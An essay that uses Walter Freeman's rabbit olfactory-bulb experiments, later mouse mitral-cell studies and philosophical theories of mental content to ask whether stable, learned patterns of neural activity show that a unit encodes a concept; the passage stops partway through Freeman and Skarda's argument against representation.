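# Do stable, learned patterns of neural activity show that a unit encodes a concept?

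## What it takes for a unit to encode a concept

Neuroscientists often say that a nerve cell or a group of them encodes an odor, a face, or a position in a room. Researchers who study artificial neural networks describe their internal parts in much the same way. Both usually argue from correlation. They record activity while an animal smells an odor or a language model processes a text, and find that one kind of activity accompanies one kind of input. If the activity recurs reliably and appeared only with training, it is natural to conclude that the animal or network has learned a concept and that the recording shows where the concept is located.

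Recordings from the olfactory system of rabbits cast doubt on whether stable, learned patterns of neural activity show that a unit encodes a concept. The neurophysiologist Walter Freeman found patterns there that recurred reliably and changed with learning, yet did not stay tied to the odors that evoked them. Probes, the small classifiers researchers use to predict labels from a language model's internal activity, raise a similar doubt.

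Suppose an experimenter inserts four electrodes into a mouse's olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose, and presents one of two odors. In the half second after odor A arrives, the electrodes typically pick up 8, 2, 5 and 1 spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which nerve cells affect one another. Odor B typically yields 3, 7, 4 and 2. Each list of four counts is an activity pattern. A unit is whatever someone claims carries the content. It might be the first electrode alone, or a fixed combination such as the first count minus the second, which is 6 for odor A and −4 for odor B. Researchers call such a combination a direction, because each pattern is a point in a four-dimensional space and the combination measures how far the point lies along one line.

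On a new trial the counts are 7, 3, 5 and 1. The squared differences between these counts and the typical pattern for A add up to 2, and those for B add up to 34, so a simple classifier outputs "A". Predicting a label from an activity pattern is called decoding, and the classifier is a decoder. A pattern tracks odor A if it occurs when and only when odor A is present, and if this stays true when the mouse moves to another cage, learns another task or grows a month older. Tracking is more demanding than decoding, because a decoder can do well on one afternoon's trials even if the pattern meets none of these conditions.

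A concept groups many different instances and can be applied correctly or wrongly to a new one. "Citrus" includes lemons, limes and grapefruit that nobody has smelled yet, and a mouse might mistake a lemon-scented detergent for one of them. A single chemical from one bottle hardly counts as a concept.

### The inference and its rivals

Set out as an argument, the inference runs:

1. A certain activity pattern recurs in the unit whenever a certain stimulus appears.
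2. The pattern was absent before training, and training produced it.
3. Therefore the unit encodes the concept that the training taught.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false, because training changes many things at once and several of them can leave a stable pattern. Suppose the mouse has learned to lick a spout for water when it smells odor A. The pattern may reflect the specific stimulus, one molecule at one concentration, without grouping it with any others. It may reflect reward value, in which case it would also appear for any other odor, tone or light that predicts water. It may reflect the lick the mouse is about to make, or the context, since the chamber and the other odors in the session are also the same from day to day. It may also reflect arousal. A mouse that has learned that an odor matters may become more alert and sniff harder when it arrives, which would change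 the airflow over the receptors in its nose and therefore the activity in the bulb.

Elapsed time can also be mistaken for content. If the experimenter presents odor A in the morning and odor B in the afternoon, any slow change in the recordings will separate the two odors, and the decoder will in effect be distinguishing morning from afternoon.

The remaining alternative explanation is that the result comes from the choice of analysis. A researcher can choose among many time windows, frequency bands and sets of electrodes, and may report the choice that works best. On 20 trials with two equally likely odors, a decoder that only guesses has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If a researcher tries 100 independent versions of the analysis and all of them only guess, the chance that at least one gets 15 or more right is about 88%. Testing the chosen version on fresh trials removes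 this problem, but it doesn't rule out reward, licking or sniffing as explanations, because they will also be present in those trials.

### A reversal

Suppose the mouse completes 200 trials. In 100 of them it smells odor A, which is always followed by water, and in the other 100 it smells odor B, which never is. A decoder trained to output "odor A" or "odor B" from the pattern is right on 90% of trials. A second researcher, who thinks the pattern represents reward, trains a decoder to output "water is coming" or "no water", and it is also right on 90% of trials.

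These data cannot favor one researcher over the other. Each trial can be labeled by odor (*o* = 1 for A, 0 for B) and by reward (*r* = 1 if water follows, 0 if not). Because *o* = *r* on every training trial, the two researchers have fitted their decoders to the same column of ones and zeros, and any decoder's output matches both labels equally often. This would still be true with more such trials, more electrodes or a better algorithm.

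The experimenter then reverses the contingency, the rule that links odor to water, so that water follows odor B and never odor A. Once the mouse has learned the new rule, both researchers apply their old decoders to new recordings without retraining them. Since *r* = 1 − *o* on every trial, each output matches exactly one of the two labels, so the two scores add up to 100%.

| | Score for "odor A" | Score for "reward" |
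|---|---|---|
| Before the reversal | 90% | 90% |
| After, if the pattern follows the odor | 90% | 10% |
| After, if the pattern follows the reward | 10% | 90% |
| After, if unrelated new patterns replace the old ones | about 50% | about 50% |

A score of 10% is far worse than guessing, and inverting that decoder's outputs would make it right 90% of the time. Retraining both decoders after the reversal would therefore bring each to 90% and hide the difference that the reversal exposed, so the decoders have to stay as they were.

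Even a clear result would not rule out some other explanations. A mouse that licks for water will lick at odor B after the reversal, so the reward and the prepared response still occur together. The experimenter could separate them by requiring a different movement for the same water. The patterns may also change with time alone, since the reversal comes after the original training. A second group of mice, kept on the old rule over the same days, would show the size of that change.

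The reversal tests for dependence rather than co-occurrence. The philosopher Fred Dretske (1983) drew this distinction in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, using the example of a neighborhood where every sphere happens to be plastic. A neural state there may depend on a thing's being spherical without depending on its being plastic. To find out which property the state depends on, someone has to present a sphere that isn't plastic, such as a wooden one.

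### Five tests

The rival explanations suggest what further evidence a claim of encoding needs. Five tests, roughly in order of difficulty, cover most of it.

1. The pattern discriminates. It differs between cases that fall under the concept and cases that do not, well enough for a decoder to succeed on trials held back from its training.
2. The pattern extends to new instances and not to mere correlates. If the concept is citrus, an unfamiliar citrus fruit should evoke it, and an unrelated odor that also promises water should not.
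3. The pattern survives changes that leave the concept the same. A new chamber, a different reward, a faster sniff or the passage of a month should make little difference.
4. Later stages use the pattern. Some other part of the brain or network responds to it in a way that matters for behavior. The best evidence is an intervention: a researcher changes the unit's activity on purpose and observes what happens downstream.
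5. The pattern can be wrong. There are possible occasions on which it occurs and the concept does not apply, and there is a reason to count these as errors.

Each test asks whether a unit encodes a specific concept, and the third shows why it matters which concept is specified. Reversing the rule changes which odor signals water but leaves the odors themselves the same. If a unit's pattern moves from odor A to odor B after the reversal, the unit has failed the test for encoding odor A but has so far passed for encoding "smell that means water". A researcher who chooses the concept after seeing the results can nearly always find one that fits, so the claim is convincing only if it specifies beforehand which changes should affect the pattern.

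The requirement that a state can be in error separates its content from whatever happens to cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. If the state in that person's brain means *cat*, it is wrong on this occasion. If its content were simply whatever causes it, it would mean *cat or windblown paper*, and it would be right. A state that is right whatever happens does not classify anything. In a starker case from the encyclopedia's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, a blow to the head sets off a person's "dog" state. Nobody wants to say that the state therefore means *blow to the head*, even though a list of its causes would include the blow as well as dogs. Something besides the list has to determine which causes fix the content.

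### Learning and use as sources of content

Learning is one candidate for that something, so the second premise of the argument should be taken more seriously than the rival explanations may suggest. Dretske defined information strictly. A signal carries the information that a thing has some property only if the probability that it has the property is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but below 1 given that prior knowledge alone. Dretske argued against any lower threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a signal could carry the information that a thing is red (probability 0.91) and the information that it is round (0.91) without carrying the information that it is red and round, since the probability of both may be lower than 0.9. The mouse's patterns match the odor on 90% of trials, so they do not meet Dretske's standard.

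Information in Dretske's sense is never false. A fuel gauge that reads "half full" when the tank is empty carries no information that the tank is half full. Information alone therefore cannot account for error, so Dretske turned to learning. During learning, some internal structures acquire the job of carrying a certain kind of information, and their content is the information "they were developed to carry". If such a structure later occurs without the condition it is supposed to indicate, the result is a false belief.

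For example, a rat might be placed in a box with a lamp and a lever that delivers food only when the lamp is on. Some state of the rat's visual system already indicates that the lamp is on, but at first that state has no connection with pressing the lever. Conditioning links the state to pressing because the state indicates that the lamp is on. Indicating this then becomes the state's function, so the state malfunctions if a reflection triggers it when the lamp is off. On this view, a state's learning history is part of what gives it content, and a pattern that appears with training has a better claim to content than one that was there before.

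Besides a change during training, the argument requires that learning connected the state to behavior, and did so because of what the state indicated. A pattern that appears because the trained mouse sniffs harder meets neither condition. The history of training also does not by itself determine whether the state was recruited to indicate odor A or coming water, because the state indicated both equally well before the reversal.

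Other philosophers hold that a signal's meaning depends on how it is used. Ruth Millikan distinguishes the producer of a signal from its consumer, and Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains the distinction with monkeys' alarm calls. The monkey that calls is the producer, and the monkeys that respond are the consumers, whose behavior determines what the call means. If they respond by hiding from threats in the air, and hiding this way helped their ancestors survive when an eagle was overhead, then the call means that an eagle is overhead, even if most calls are false alarms.

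In a brain, the producer and consumer of a pattern are both circuits. If the circuit downstream of the mouse's olfactory bulb uses the pattern only to start licking, then on Millikan's approach the pattern's content is roughly *water available now*, the condition under which licking is rewarded. A circuit that used the same pattern to sort odors for several purposes would give it a different content, even though the recordings could be identical. This partly resolves the ambiguity left by the training history, but it also means that nobody can determine the content without knowing how the downstream circuit uses the pattern.

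Nicholas Shea, another philosopher in this tradition, gives both correlation and use a role. The correlation can be imperfect, but it must help explain how the system succeeds at a task that natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival has stabilized. A correlation that doesn't help explain success gives a state no content, even if experimenters find it useful. Experimenters therefore need to support decoding results with evidence that the system uses the activity, which is harder to get. Even a successful intervention can mislead, because strong artificial stimulation may affect behavior by a route that the brain never uses on its own.

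### Brette's objection to neural codes

The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks the problem starts with the word "code". One of the three reasons given in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018) is that what a neuron's activity stands for depends on details of the experiment that the activity itself does not contain. For example, one type of cone cell in the eye is equally likely to absorb a photon at 467 nanometers, which people see as blue, and at 582 nanometers, which they see as yellow. It also responds more to brighter light. An experimenter who keeps brightness constant and varies the wavelength over a suitable range can work out the wavelength from the response, and may report that the cell encodes wavelength. Outside that experiment, many combinations of wavelength and brightness could produce the same response. Brette also argues, in *Rate vs. timing (XIV)*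 on a personal website, that calling a firing rate a code for some quantity adds nothing empirical to the finding that the rate varies with it.

Brette's second reason is that a code is informative only to someone who already knows what its symbols stand for. The experimenter can interpret the mouse's neural activity because they know which odor was in the bottle, but the mouse has to build up its knowledge from the relations between what it senses and what it does. The third reason is that a chain from stimulus to code to decoder to behavior does not match the timing and causal structure of neural activity. Experimenters count spikes over a half-second window for convenience, but each spike acts on other cells at a particular moment, in circuits full of loops.

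Twenty-seven commentaries accompanied the article. Brette's reply, *Neural coding* (2019), discusses the example of the heart, whose cells also produce spikes. These cells fire faster when an animal runs, so a decoder could estimate running speed from them, but hardly anyone would say that the heart encodes running speed. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, objected that this would not be a "reasonable coding analysis". Brette answered that the dispute is about what makes an analysis reasonable. Other commentators proposed asking what the brain could decode instead of what the experimenter can. Brette rejected this too, arguing that a brain does not translate its own activity back into odors and wavelengths, and that an inner reader would itself need explaining.

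The first of Brette's reasons generalizes the lesson of the reversal and is hard to reject. The objection to inner readers applies less widely than it seems to, because the fourth test needs no reader. It requires only that changing the activity changes later activity or behavior in a way that fits the proposed content. The test also excludes the heart, because nothing in the body is known to use the heart's spikes as an indication of running speed. Brette does not reject representation altogether, but treats it as something to explain through processes with certain properties, and accepts in the reply that the coding metaphor can suit the conversion of light into nerve signals in the eye.

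### What researchers mean by "representation"

Much of this discussion would be unnecessary if scientists already required evidence that neural activity is used, and that it can be in error, before saying that it represents something. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how researchers apply the word "represents". They sent out 14,338 invitations, many of which university servers blocked, and advertised the survey online; 736 people completed it. The analysis covered neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Participants read short descriptions of experiments in which brain activity responded to pictures such as faces. They then rated on a seven-point scale whether the activity represented the stimulus, was about it, identified it, carried information about it, responded to it or processed it.

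A very large majority of respondents agreed that cognition involves representations. When asked about particular cases, neuroscientists and psychologists accepted that the activity responded to the stimulus, processed it and carried information about it, but their average answer for "represents", "is about" and "identifies" was "neither agree nor disagree". Individual answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps.

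The descriptions also varied in whether the activity came from a single neuron or a whole brain area, but this made very little difference. Psychologists were more willing to say that an area represented faces when it responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses. Among neuroscientists, this effect was too small to be statistically significant. Evidence that a wider network used the activity had no detectable effect on either group's use of "represents". When an area that normally responds to faces responded once to a house, both groups declined to call this a misrepresentation.

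Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is imprecise and that researchers do not separate representations from natural signs. Unlike smoke, which is a natural sign of fire, a map can misrepresent what it stands for. Favela would prefer to stop using the word. Richmond (2023), in a commentary with the same title, called the case against the concept premature and disputed the assumption that a concept must sort brain activity neatly into representations and everything else to belong in science. The midpoint answers may also reflect caution, since a careful scientist with only a paragraph and a graph might well decline to commit. Caution does not easily explain the condition about use, where participants learned more of what philosophers consider relevant and answered "represents" much as before, although a description of a network is weaker evidence than an intervention.

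In Middlebrooks's *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term ‘representation’?* (2025), a recorded discussion among Favela, Machery and three of their critics, John Krakauer traced the laboratory use of "representation" to early work on vision, where the word came to mean activity that correlates with a stimulus. Rosa Cao, a neuroscientist turned philosopher, was content for researchers to keep using it this way. Cao thought the harm comes when someone moves from this sense to mental representation and treats the correlation as an explanation.

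## Rabbits trained to tell odors apart

Freeman's laboratory at Berkeley spent twelve years looking for the kind of correlation that many neuroscientists would call a representation. Adrian and Le Gros Clark had suggested that odors differ partly in where they excite the olfactory bulb. Receptor cells in the nose respond more to some odors than to others, and their fibers reach the bulb in a roughly orderly arrangement, so different odors should produce different spatial patterns there. *Spatial EEG Patterns, Non-linear Dynamics and Perception* (Freeman and Skarda, 1985) describes four experiments that tested this prediction.

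The researchers first lowered ten fine wires into the olfactory bulbs of rabbits and recorded the spikes near each wire. Activity rose with every breath and whenever a rabbit became aroused or explored, but it had no detectable relation to the odor. Ten wires were too few to reveal a spatial pattern, and adding more was impractical, so the researchers used a grid of 64 electrodes to record the electroencephalogram (EEG), the fluctuating voltage that thousands of cells produce together. The grid stayed on the bulb after surgery and covered about a fifth of its surface.

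When a hungry or thirsty rabbit inhales, this voltage oscillates about 40 to 80 times a second for roughly a tenth of a second and then subsides. Freeman called this a burst. During a burst, all 64 electrodes pick up nearly the same waveform at different strengths. If *w*(*t*) is the shared waveform, the voltage at electrode *i* is roughly *a*ᵢ × *w*(*t*), and the list of 64 strengths *a*₁ to *a*₆₄ is the amplitude pattern. If three neighboring electrodes have strengths of 40, 20 and 10 microvolts on one breath and the same strengths on the next, their part of the pattern is unchanged, even if the oscillation is faster or less regular. Plotted over the surface of the bulb, the strengths form a contour map.

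In the second experiment, the researchers used this grid on untrained rabbits and presented each with up to 24 odors. Each rabbit had its own recognizable map, but the map did not depend on the odor. Bursts recorded with an odor differed from odorless bursts no more than odorless bursts differed from one another, even though the rabbits often sniffed at the odors. The bulb may still have responded differently to each odor without the electrodes detecting it, because tissue blurs the voltage before it reaches them. Freeman and Skarda estimated that for patterns at the scale of the glomeruli, the small clusters where the receptor fibers end, only about one ten-thousandth of the signal's amplitude reaches the surface.

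### Sawdust and banana

Freeman had noticed that the EEG varied mainly with arousal and attention, so in the third experiment he and Schneider made the odor significant to the rabbits by pairing it with a brief electric shock. They trained six rabbits on one odor at a time, and the rabbits soon began to sniff more when it arrived. In the first session, the map during the odor differed from the map just before it. By the third session this difference had disappeared, and the map had taken a new form that occurred with or without the odor. A new odor in the fourth session and another in the seventh had the same effect. In the tenth session the researchers brought back the first odor, and another new map emerged instead of the one from the first session. The map did not change when odors came without a shock or when shocks followed a light or a sound.

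Freeman's best-known example probably comes from *The Physiology of Perception* (Freeman, 1991), a *Scientific American* article that shows three contour maps of activity in one rabbit's olfactory bulb. The first appeared after the rabbit had learned to associate the smell of sawdust with a particular reinforcement. The rabbit then learned the smell of banana, which produced a different map, and when it smelled sawdust again, a third map appeared. Freeman concluded that experience determines the bulb's activity more than the stimulus does, since otherwise sawdust would always produce the same map.

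The article does not give the origin of the maps, but Freeman and Skarda had published a similar, dated series from one rabbit in the shock experiment. In that series, the first sawdust map is dated October 13, 1976. Maps for amyl acetate, which smells of banana, and for butyl alcohol followed in November and December, and the second sawdust map is dated February 15, 1977.

If the example does come from this rabbit, it suggests that the map was never specific to sawdust. Sawdust predicted shock both times, so the map changed even though the odor and its consequence stayed the same. In the meantime, the rabbit had learned two other odors and 125 days had passed. The map had also changed earlier in October, when the rabbit was only getting used to the recording apparatus. Most importantly, bursts with and without the odor became indistinguishable by the third session of training. The settled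 map was therefore the rabbit's map during the weeks of sawdust training, and it probably appeared whenever the rabbit inhaled, whether or not sawdust was present. If so, the later change in the map does not show that a pattern lost its connection to sawdust.

Freeman at first interpreted the persistent map as an image of the odor the rabbit expected. Freeman and Skarda withdrew this interpretation, partly because training with one odor at a time cannot show whether the bulb distinguishes two odors.

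### Licking at one odor and sniffing at the other

The fourth experiment therefore used two odors in the same session. Viana Di Prisco and Freeman (1985), in *Odor-related bulbar EEG spatial pattern analysis during appetitive conditioning in rabbits*, presented thirsty rabbits with one odor that signaled water (the CS+) and another that did not (the CS−), in random order. The rabbits learned to lick in response to the CS+ and sniffed more in response to both odors. Skarda and Freeman (1987), in *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world*, report that five rabbits went through 18 sessions each, with ten trials per odor in each session. Each trial yielded three bursts before the odor and three during it, which makes 10,800 bursts in total.

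The amplitudes as first measured distinguished odor from plain air but not one odor from the other. The group then broke each burst into five waveforms common to all the electrodes and checked which part of the signal could identify the odor. Only the amplitude pattern of the strongest waveform could. Its exact frequency, its timing at different electrodes and the weaker waveforms could not. Freeman and Viana Di Prisco (1986), in *Relation of Olfactory EEG to Behavior: Time Series Analysis*, also found that only bursts with a main frequency above 55 cycles per second had reproducible patterns. The slower bursts were disorderly, and the researchers left them out. According to Freeman and Skarda, this removed about a fifth of the bursts in plain air and nearly half of those with an odor. Freeman's statement in 1991 that the same map emerges every time an animal sniffs a given odor is too strong,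 because almost half the sniffs produced no reproducible map.

To measure success, the researchers averaged the patterns for each odor and assigned each burst to the nearer average. They did the same with the bursts before each odor, when the air was still plain and the two groups should not differ, and subtracted that percentage correct from the percentage correct for the odor bursts. For example, 75% correct for the odor bursts and 55% for the earlier ones would give a difference of 20 points. They then adjusted their filters, the assumed depth of the signal's source and the 55-cycle cutoff to maximize this difference.

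The subtraction only partly guards against the risk of choosing an analysis by its results, but other findings are more reassuring. The best setting for depth, about half a millimeter, was close to the depth at which earlier recordings had located the source of the current. Analyses fitted to one session worked about as well on the others, classifying 58 to 83% of bursts correctly. The sorting also matched what the rabbits had learned. Four of the five rabbits learned to tell the odors apart, and their bursts could be sorted by odor. The fifth did not learn, and its bursts could be sorted by whether it smelled an odor or plain air, but not by which odor it smelled. This is a useful check, although it depends on a single animal.

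When the group discarded electrodes at random, accuracy fell gradually and it hardly mattered which ones remained, so no particular electrode carried the information. Freeman and Baird (1987), in *Relation of Olfactory EEG to Behavior: Spatial Analysis*, inferred that the whole bulb contributes to its output when a rabbit tells odors apart, even though each odor excites only some of the bulb's input fibers. Any encoding of an odor in these recordings would therefore be in the map as a whole.

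### Three stages of training

The 18 sessions fell into three stages of six, with a different pairing of odors in each.

| Stage | Odor followed by water | Odor not followed by water |
|---|---|---|
| I | A | B |
| II | C | B |
| III | C | A |

In *Relation of Olfactory EEG to Behavior: Factor Analysis*, Freeman and Grajski (1987) summarized each map with a few factors, sets of electrodes whose amplitudes rise and fall together. Using these factors, they classified 65 to 80% of bursts correctly over all trials and 75 to 90% on trials where the rabbit had responded correctly. The factors stayed much the same within a stage and changed between stages.

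The percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Freeman and Skarda report an average of 73% for these sessions and give the chance level as 33%, which implies three equally likely answers: plain air, CS+ and CS−. A classifier that always recognized plain air but only guessed between the odors would be right on all of the plain-air group and half of each odor group, or 67% overall if the groups were the same size. The main evidence that the maps distinguish the odors from each other is therefore the direct comparison of CS+ and CS− bursts, which the researchers made on sessions from the first stage.

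Within a stage, the maps did distinguish one odor from the other, so these experiments don't show that the bulb's activity is unrelated to the stimulus. The maps' failure to track odors appears only when the stages are compared. Odor A signaled water in stage I and nothing in stage III, so a change in its map could reflect its new meaning. But odor B had the same consequence in stages I and II, as did odor C in stages II and III. Skarda and Freeman write that the entire set of maps appeared to change whenever the experimenters introduced a new CS+ or turned an old one into a CS−. If so, the maps for B and C changed even though neither the odors nor their consequences did.

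This result counts against two proposals about what the maps encode. A map that encoded the chemical should have stayed the same through every change of stage, and a map that encoded "smell that means water" should have stayed with C from stage II to stage III. The result does fit something like "the rewarded odor in the present task", where the map depends on which other odor the rabbit has to tell it from. Freeman explained the changes by analogy with an associative memory, in which storing a new item slightly alters the connections that hold the old ones. On this account, the maps for B and C change as a side effect of learning something else, and the change need not mean anything to the rabbit.

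### How large the change was

Freeman's descriptions of the change differ a good deal. In the 1991 article, he writes that the map for an odor changes "strikingly" when the reinforcement changes, but later that when an odor becomes meaningful, the patterns for all the others undergo "slight modification". Skarda and Freeman report that the change between stages amounted to 7% of the variance between sessions within a stage. The maps therefore varied about fourteen times as much from one day to the next under a constant rule as they did because of a new rule.

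A small change can still be systematic, since a new rule may shift the maps slightly in a consistent direction while they also vary from day to day for reasons unrelated to odors. Freeman and Skarda did find sharp breaks in the factors at the boundaries between stages. The difference between two odors within a stage was also small compared with the features that made each rabbit's map recognizable. But the 7% figure makes it hard to accept that a new map simply replaces the old one. Fitting a classifier in stage I and applying it to odor A in stage III without refitting, as with the fixed decoders when the mouse's odors were reversed, would show how much of the old pattern survived.

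### Elapsed time, sniffing and licking

Each new stage came later than the last, so the maps could have changed with time alone. But maps in untrained rabbits kept their outline for months, and in trained rabbits the factors changed abruptly between stages instead of gradually throughout. Testing this properly would still require a group of rabbits trained on A and B for all 18 sessions, because the untrained rabbits had no odor-specific maps that could have changed, and later work in mice has found that responses to odors can drift over weeks.

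Sniffing is harder to rule out. Viana Di Prisco and Freeman compared the burst that came right after the odor arrived, before the rabbit began to sniff, with the bursts during sniffing and before licking. Only the later bursts differed from those in plain air. This would happen if sniffing produced the difference, but also if the bulb needed more than one breath to form its pattern. The first explanation fits the rabbit that never learned to tell the odors apart, whose bursts still differed between odor and air. Sniffing is a weaker explanation of the difference between the two odors, because the rabbits sniffed at both. But Skarda and Freeman describe the response to the CS+ as licking with or without sniffing, so the rabbits may have breathed differently in response to the two odors.

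The researchers analyzed bursts from before the jaw began to move, which excludes licking itself but not preparation for it. Classification also worked on trials where the rabbit failed to respond or responded wrongly, so the maps cannot have depended entirely on the coming movement. But it worked less well on those trials, and Skarda and Freeman concluded that the EEG contains both sensory and motor information. The experiment could not fully separate the two within one stage, because licking was always the correct response to the same odor.

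### Norepinephrine

One series of experiments blocked some of the receptors for the chemical norepinephrine while rabbits learned. A small group of cells in the brainstem releases norepinephrine widely in the brain, including the bulb, when something arouses an animal. In *Chemical dependencies of learning in the rabbit olfactory bulb* (1986), Gray, Freeman and Skinner placed thin tubes in both bulbs of six rabbits and paired an odor with shock. During training, each rabbit received either propranolol, which blocks some norepinephrine receptors, or the same fluid without the drug. After two sessions, the rabbit learned a new odor under the other condition.

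With the plain fluid, the map changed on the second and third breaths after the odor arrived, but this learned change did not appear with propranolol. Injecting norepinephrine strengthened the change in response to a novel odor. The researchers also checked that propranolol was not simply numbing the tissue, which it can do at high doses.

Learning therefore changes the map through a chemical process in the bulb, and the new map does not simply copy input from the nose. The role of this process is less clear. Freeman and Skarda treated norepinephrine as the signal of reinforcement, which allows connections between active cells to strengthen. Gray and colleagues concluded more cautiously that it may keep the bulb from getting used to an odor, which otherwise happens quickly when nothing follows the odor. On that view, norepinephrine preserves a response to odors that matter without recording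 what they predict. The experiment also intervened only while the map was forming, so it did not test whether the rest of the brain uses the finished map to recognize the odor.

### Single cells and learned significance

An EEG map averages over thousands of cells, most of which don't send the bulb's output to the rest of the brain. Later researchers recorded from mitral cells, which do send it, in behaving animals. Kay and Laurent (1999), in *Odor- and context-dependent modulation of mitral cell activity in behaving rats*, trained rats to distinguish two odors with different reinforcers, then swapped the reinforcers. Only 11% of the mitral cells changed their firing rate in an odor-selective way while the rat sampled the odor, but 94% changed it during particular behaviors before or after. Doucette and Restrepo (2008), in *Profound Context-Dependent Plasticity of Mitral Cell Responses in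 Olfactory Bulb*, pointed out that the 11% was only six cells, too few to show whether they responded to the odors or to the actions that went with them.

Doucette and Restrepo ran a reversal much like the one imagined for the mouse. They implanted small arrays of electrodes in the olfactory bulbs of eight mice and recorded from 660 sources, 189 of them single cells and the rest small clusters, most likely of mitral cells. A thirsty mouse had to lick a tube when it smelled odor A and could ignore a mixture of A with a second odor. Only one source fired differently on the two kinds of trial in the second before the odor arrived, compared with 95 during the odor. The difference usually developed as the mouse learned. Somewhat fewer sources showed it by the end of the session, although the mice were still deciding just as quickly.

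On trials where the mice made mistakes, the cells' activity mostly followed the odor rather than what the mouse did or apparently expected. When a mouse licked at the unrewarded mixture, the cells fired much as they did when it correctly held back. When it failed to lick at odor A, their firing was somewhat less typical, but still closer to their usual response to A than to their response to the mixture.

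The next day the researchers rewarded the mixture and not odor A. Of the sources that distinguished the odors on both days, 17 (89.5%) reversed their response. One cluster that had fired less for the mixture on the first day now fired more for it. The responses of these 17 sources depended on which odor currently signaled water. However, about three quarters of the sources that distinguished the odors did so under only one rule, and the researchers could not be certain that an electrode had picked up the same cells on both days.

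In another task, both A and the mixture earned water, and the mice only had to distinguish them from a third odor that they already knew was unrewarded. None of 200 sources developed different responses to A and the mixture. Such a difference appeared only when the mice had to treat the two odors differently, and neither exposure to both odors nor reward alone produced it. This agrees with the rabbit results, in which the maps also depended on the task as a whole, and extends the finding to cells that carry the bulb's output.

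Later recordings clarify the role of sniffing. In *Active Sampling State Dynamically Enhances Olfactory Bulb Odor Representation* (2018), Jordan, Fukunaga and colleagues recorded from individual output cells while mice learned. Motivated mice began to sniff more actively, and the changes in the cells' responses closely matched this change in sniffing, sometimes within the first sniff. The researchers then induced fast sniffing in other behavioral states and found that the changes during active sampling were larger than the extra input from the nose could explain. Sniffing thus accounts for some of the effect of learning but not all of it. *Lack of Pattern Separation in Sensory Inputs to the Olfactory Bulb* (2017) also suggests that input from the nose does not fully explain the effect. The signals arriving from the nose did not become more distinct during a week of training that made mitral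 cells respond more differently to two similar odors. Other studies have found that learning does strengthen those signals, for instance when an odor predicts something frightening, so the change may not always begin in the bulb.

Recent work has begun to identify the cells involved. *Value-related learning in the olfactory bulb occurs through pathway-dependent perisomatic inhibition* (2024) reports that an odor that predicts water comes to suppress many mitral cells, and attributes this to inhibition near the cell body. *Dopaminergic short axon cells integrate sensory and top–down inputs* (2025) reports that learning mainly enhances reward-associated input in another group of cells in the mouse bulb. In *Experience-Dependent Plasticity of Periglomerular Cells in the Olfactory Bulb*, Ide, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) followed inhibitory cells near the bulb's surface in mice for several days.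 The cells' responses weakened when the mice merely smelled the odors repeatedly, and training strengthened them only for rewarded odors. A stronger response to a rewarded odor can still be a response to that particular odor rather than to its value. These results show that learned value affects the bulb, but they don't show that the cells encode value, for which the reversal is better evidence.

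## Did the rabbit recordings refute internal representation?

Freeman took the rabbit experiments to show that the maps in the olfactory bulb fail to track odors. He and Christine Skarda eventually went further and argued that animals do not represent their surroundings at all. A few years earlier, he had believed the opposite. *A Physiological Hypothesis of Perception* (Freeman, 1981) began from the idea that the brain makes "representations of the outside world" within itself. He located these representations in the bursts, which he took to be the physical side of mental images, and thought that they guided movement and predicted what the senses would pick up next.

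By 1985 Freeman had changed his mind. He and Skarda titled one section of their review "A retraction on 'representation'" and called the concept unnecessary and inconsistent with their data. One reason was a failed prediction. Freeman had reasoned that if the map showed the odor a rabbit expected, the timing of the oscillation at different electrodes should show whether that odor had arrived, but it did not.

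The position varied in strength after that. In a 1987 paper, Skarda and Freeman still wrote of odor-specific information in the bulb, and they mainly attacked the idea that the brain applies rules to symbols as a digital computer does. In their response to the commentaries published with the paper, they again called representation unnecessary for explaining behavior. In a 1990 paper, *Representations: Who Needs Them?*, they observed that biologists had traditionally done without the term, preferring words such as "command" that suggest a process rather than a symbol. Yet a year later, Freeman described an amplitude map as "representing a given odorant".

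### How the model works

The model starts from the problem of how the bulb can treat every sniff of an odor alike. Because of turbulence in the nose, each sniff excites only a few of the receptors sensitive to that odor, and different ones each time.

Freeman proposed that learning strengthens the connections between mitral cells that are active together when an odor arrives with reinforcement. The idea that joint activity strengthens connections is known as the Hebb rule. The linked cells form what Freeman called a nerve cell assembly, perhaps 1 to 5% of the total. Input to any part of the assembly then quickly excites the rest. In his group's simulations, strengthening the connections by 25 to 40% could make the bulb 40,000 times more sensitive to the odor.

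Between breaths, the bulb is active but disordered. Inhalation brings a surge of input from the nose. Excited cells respond more strongly to further input than resting ones do, so excitation produces more excitation until the whole bulb switches abruptly into a burst. The cell assembly that the odor has excited by then determines the burst's amplitude pattern. During the burst, the cells respond mainly to one another and hardly at all to input from the nose. Exhalation returns the bulb to its disordered state, so it can respond to the next sniff.

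Freeman described the learned patterns as attractors. An attractor is a state, or a repeating cycle of states, that a system settles into from many starting points. A ball released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, so the bottom is the attractor and the inside of the bowl is its basin. In the model, the bulb has one attractor for each odor the animal has learned to discriminate, and each attractor's basin consists of all the sets of active receptors that lead to the same burst. An unfamiliar odor falls into none of these basins and leaves the bulb disordered, in what Skarda and Freeman called an "I don't know" state. If reinforcement follows, a new attractor forms and the others shift slightly. Freeman also found that teaching a new odor to a computer simulation of the olfactory system changed its maps for the old ones.

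Much of this was conjecture. Skarda and Freeman acknowledged that they had never observed an assembly and that the evidence for excitatory connections between mitral cells was indirect. In one commentary, Michael Corner and André Noest pointed out that the published equations treated the bulb as a single lump, so they could not produce a spatial map. The simulation Freeman described in 1991 did produce maps.

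### The argument against representation

Put together from the 1985 and 1987 papers, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The pattern that an odor evokes depends on learning, and it changes when the animal learns something else. It is therefore not a fixed copy of the stimulus.
2. A representation would have to be a stored pattern that the brain retrieves and compares with the input from the nose.
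3. The bulb stores no such patterns. Between sniffs it has only tendencies to respond in certain ways, and a burst exists only after the odor has arrived.
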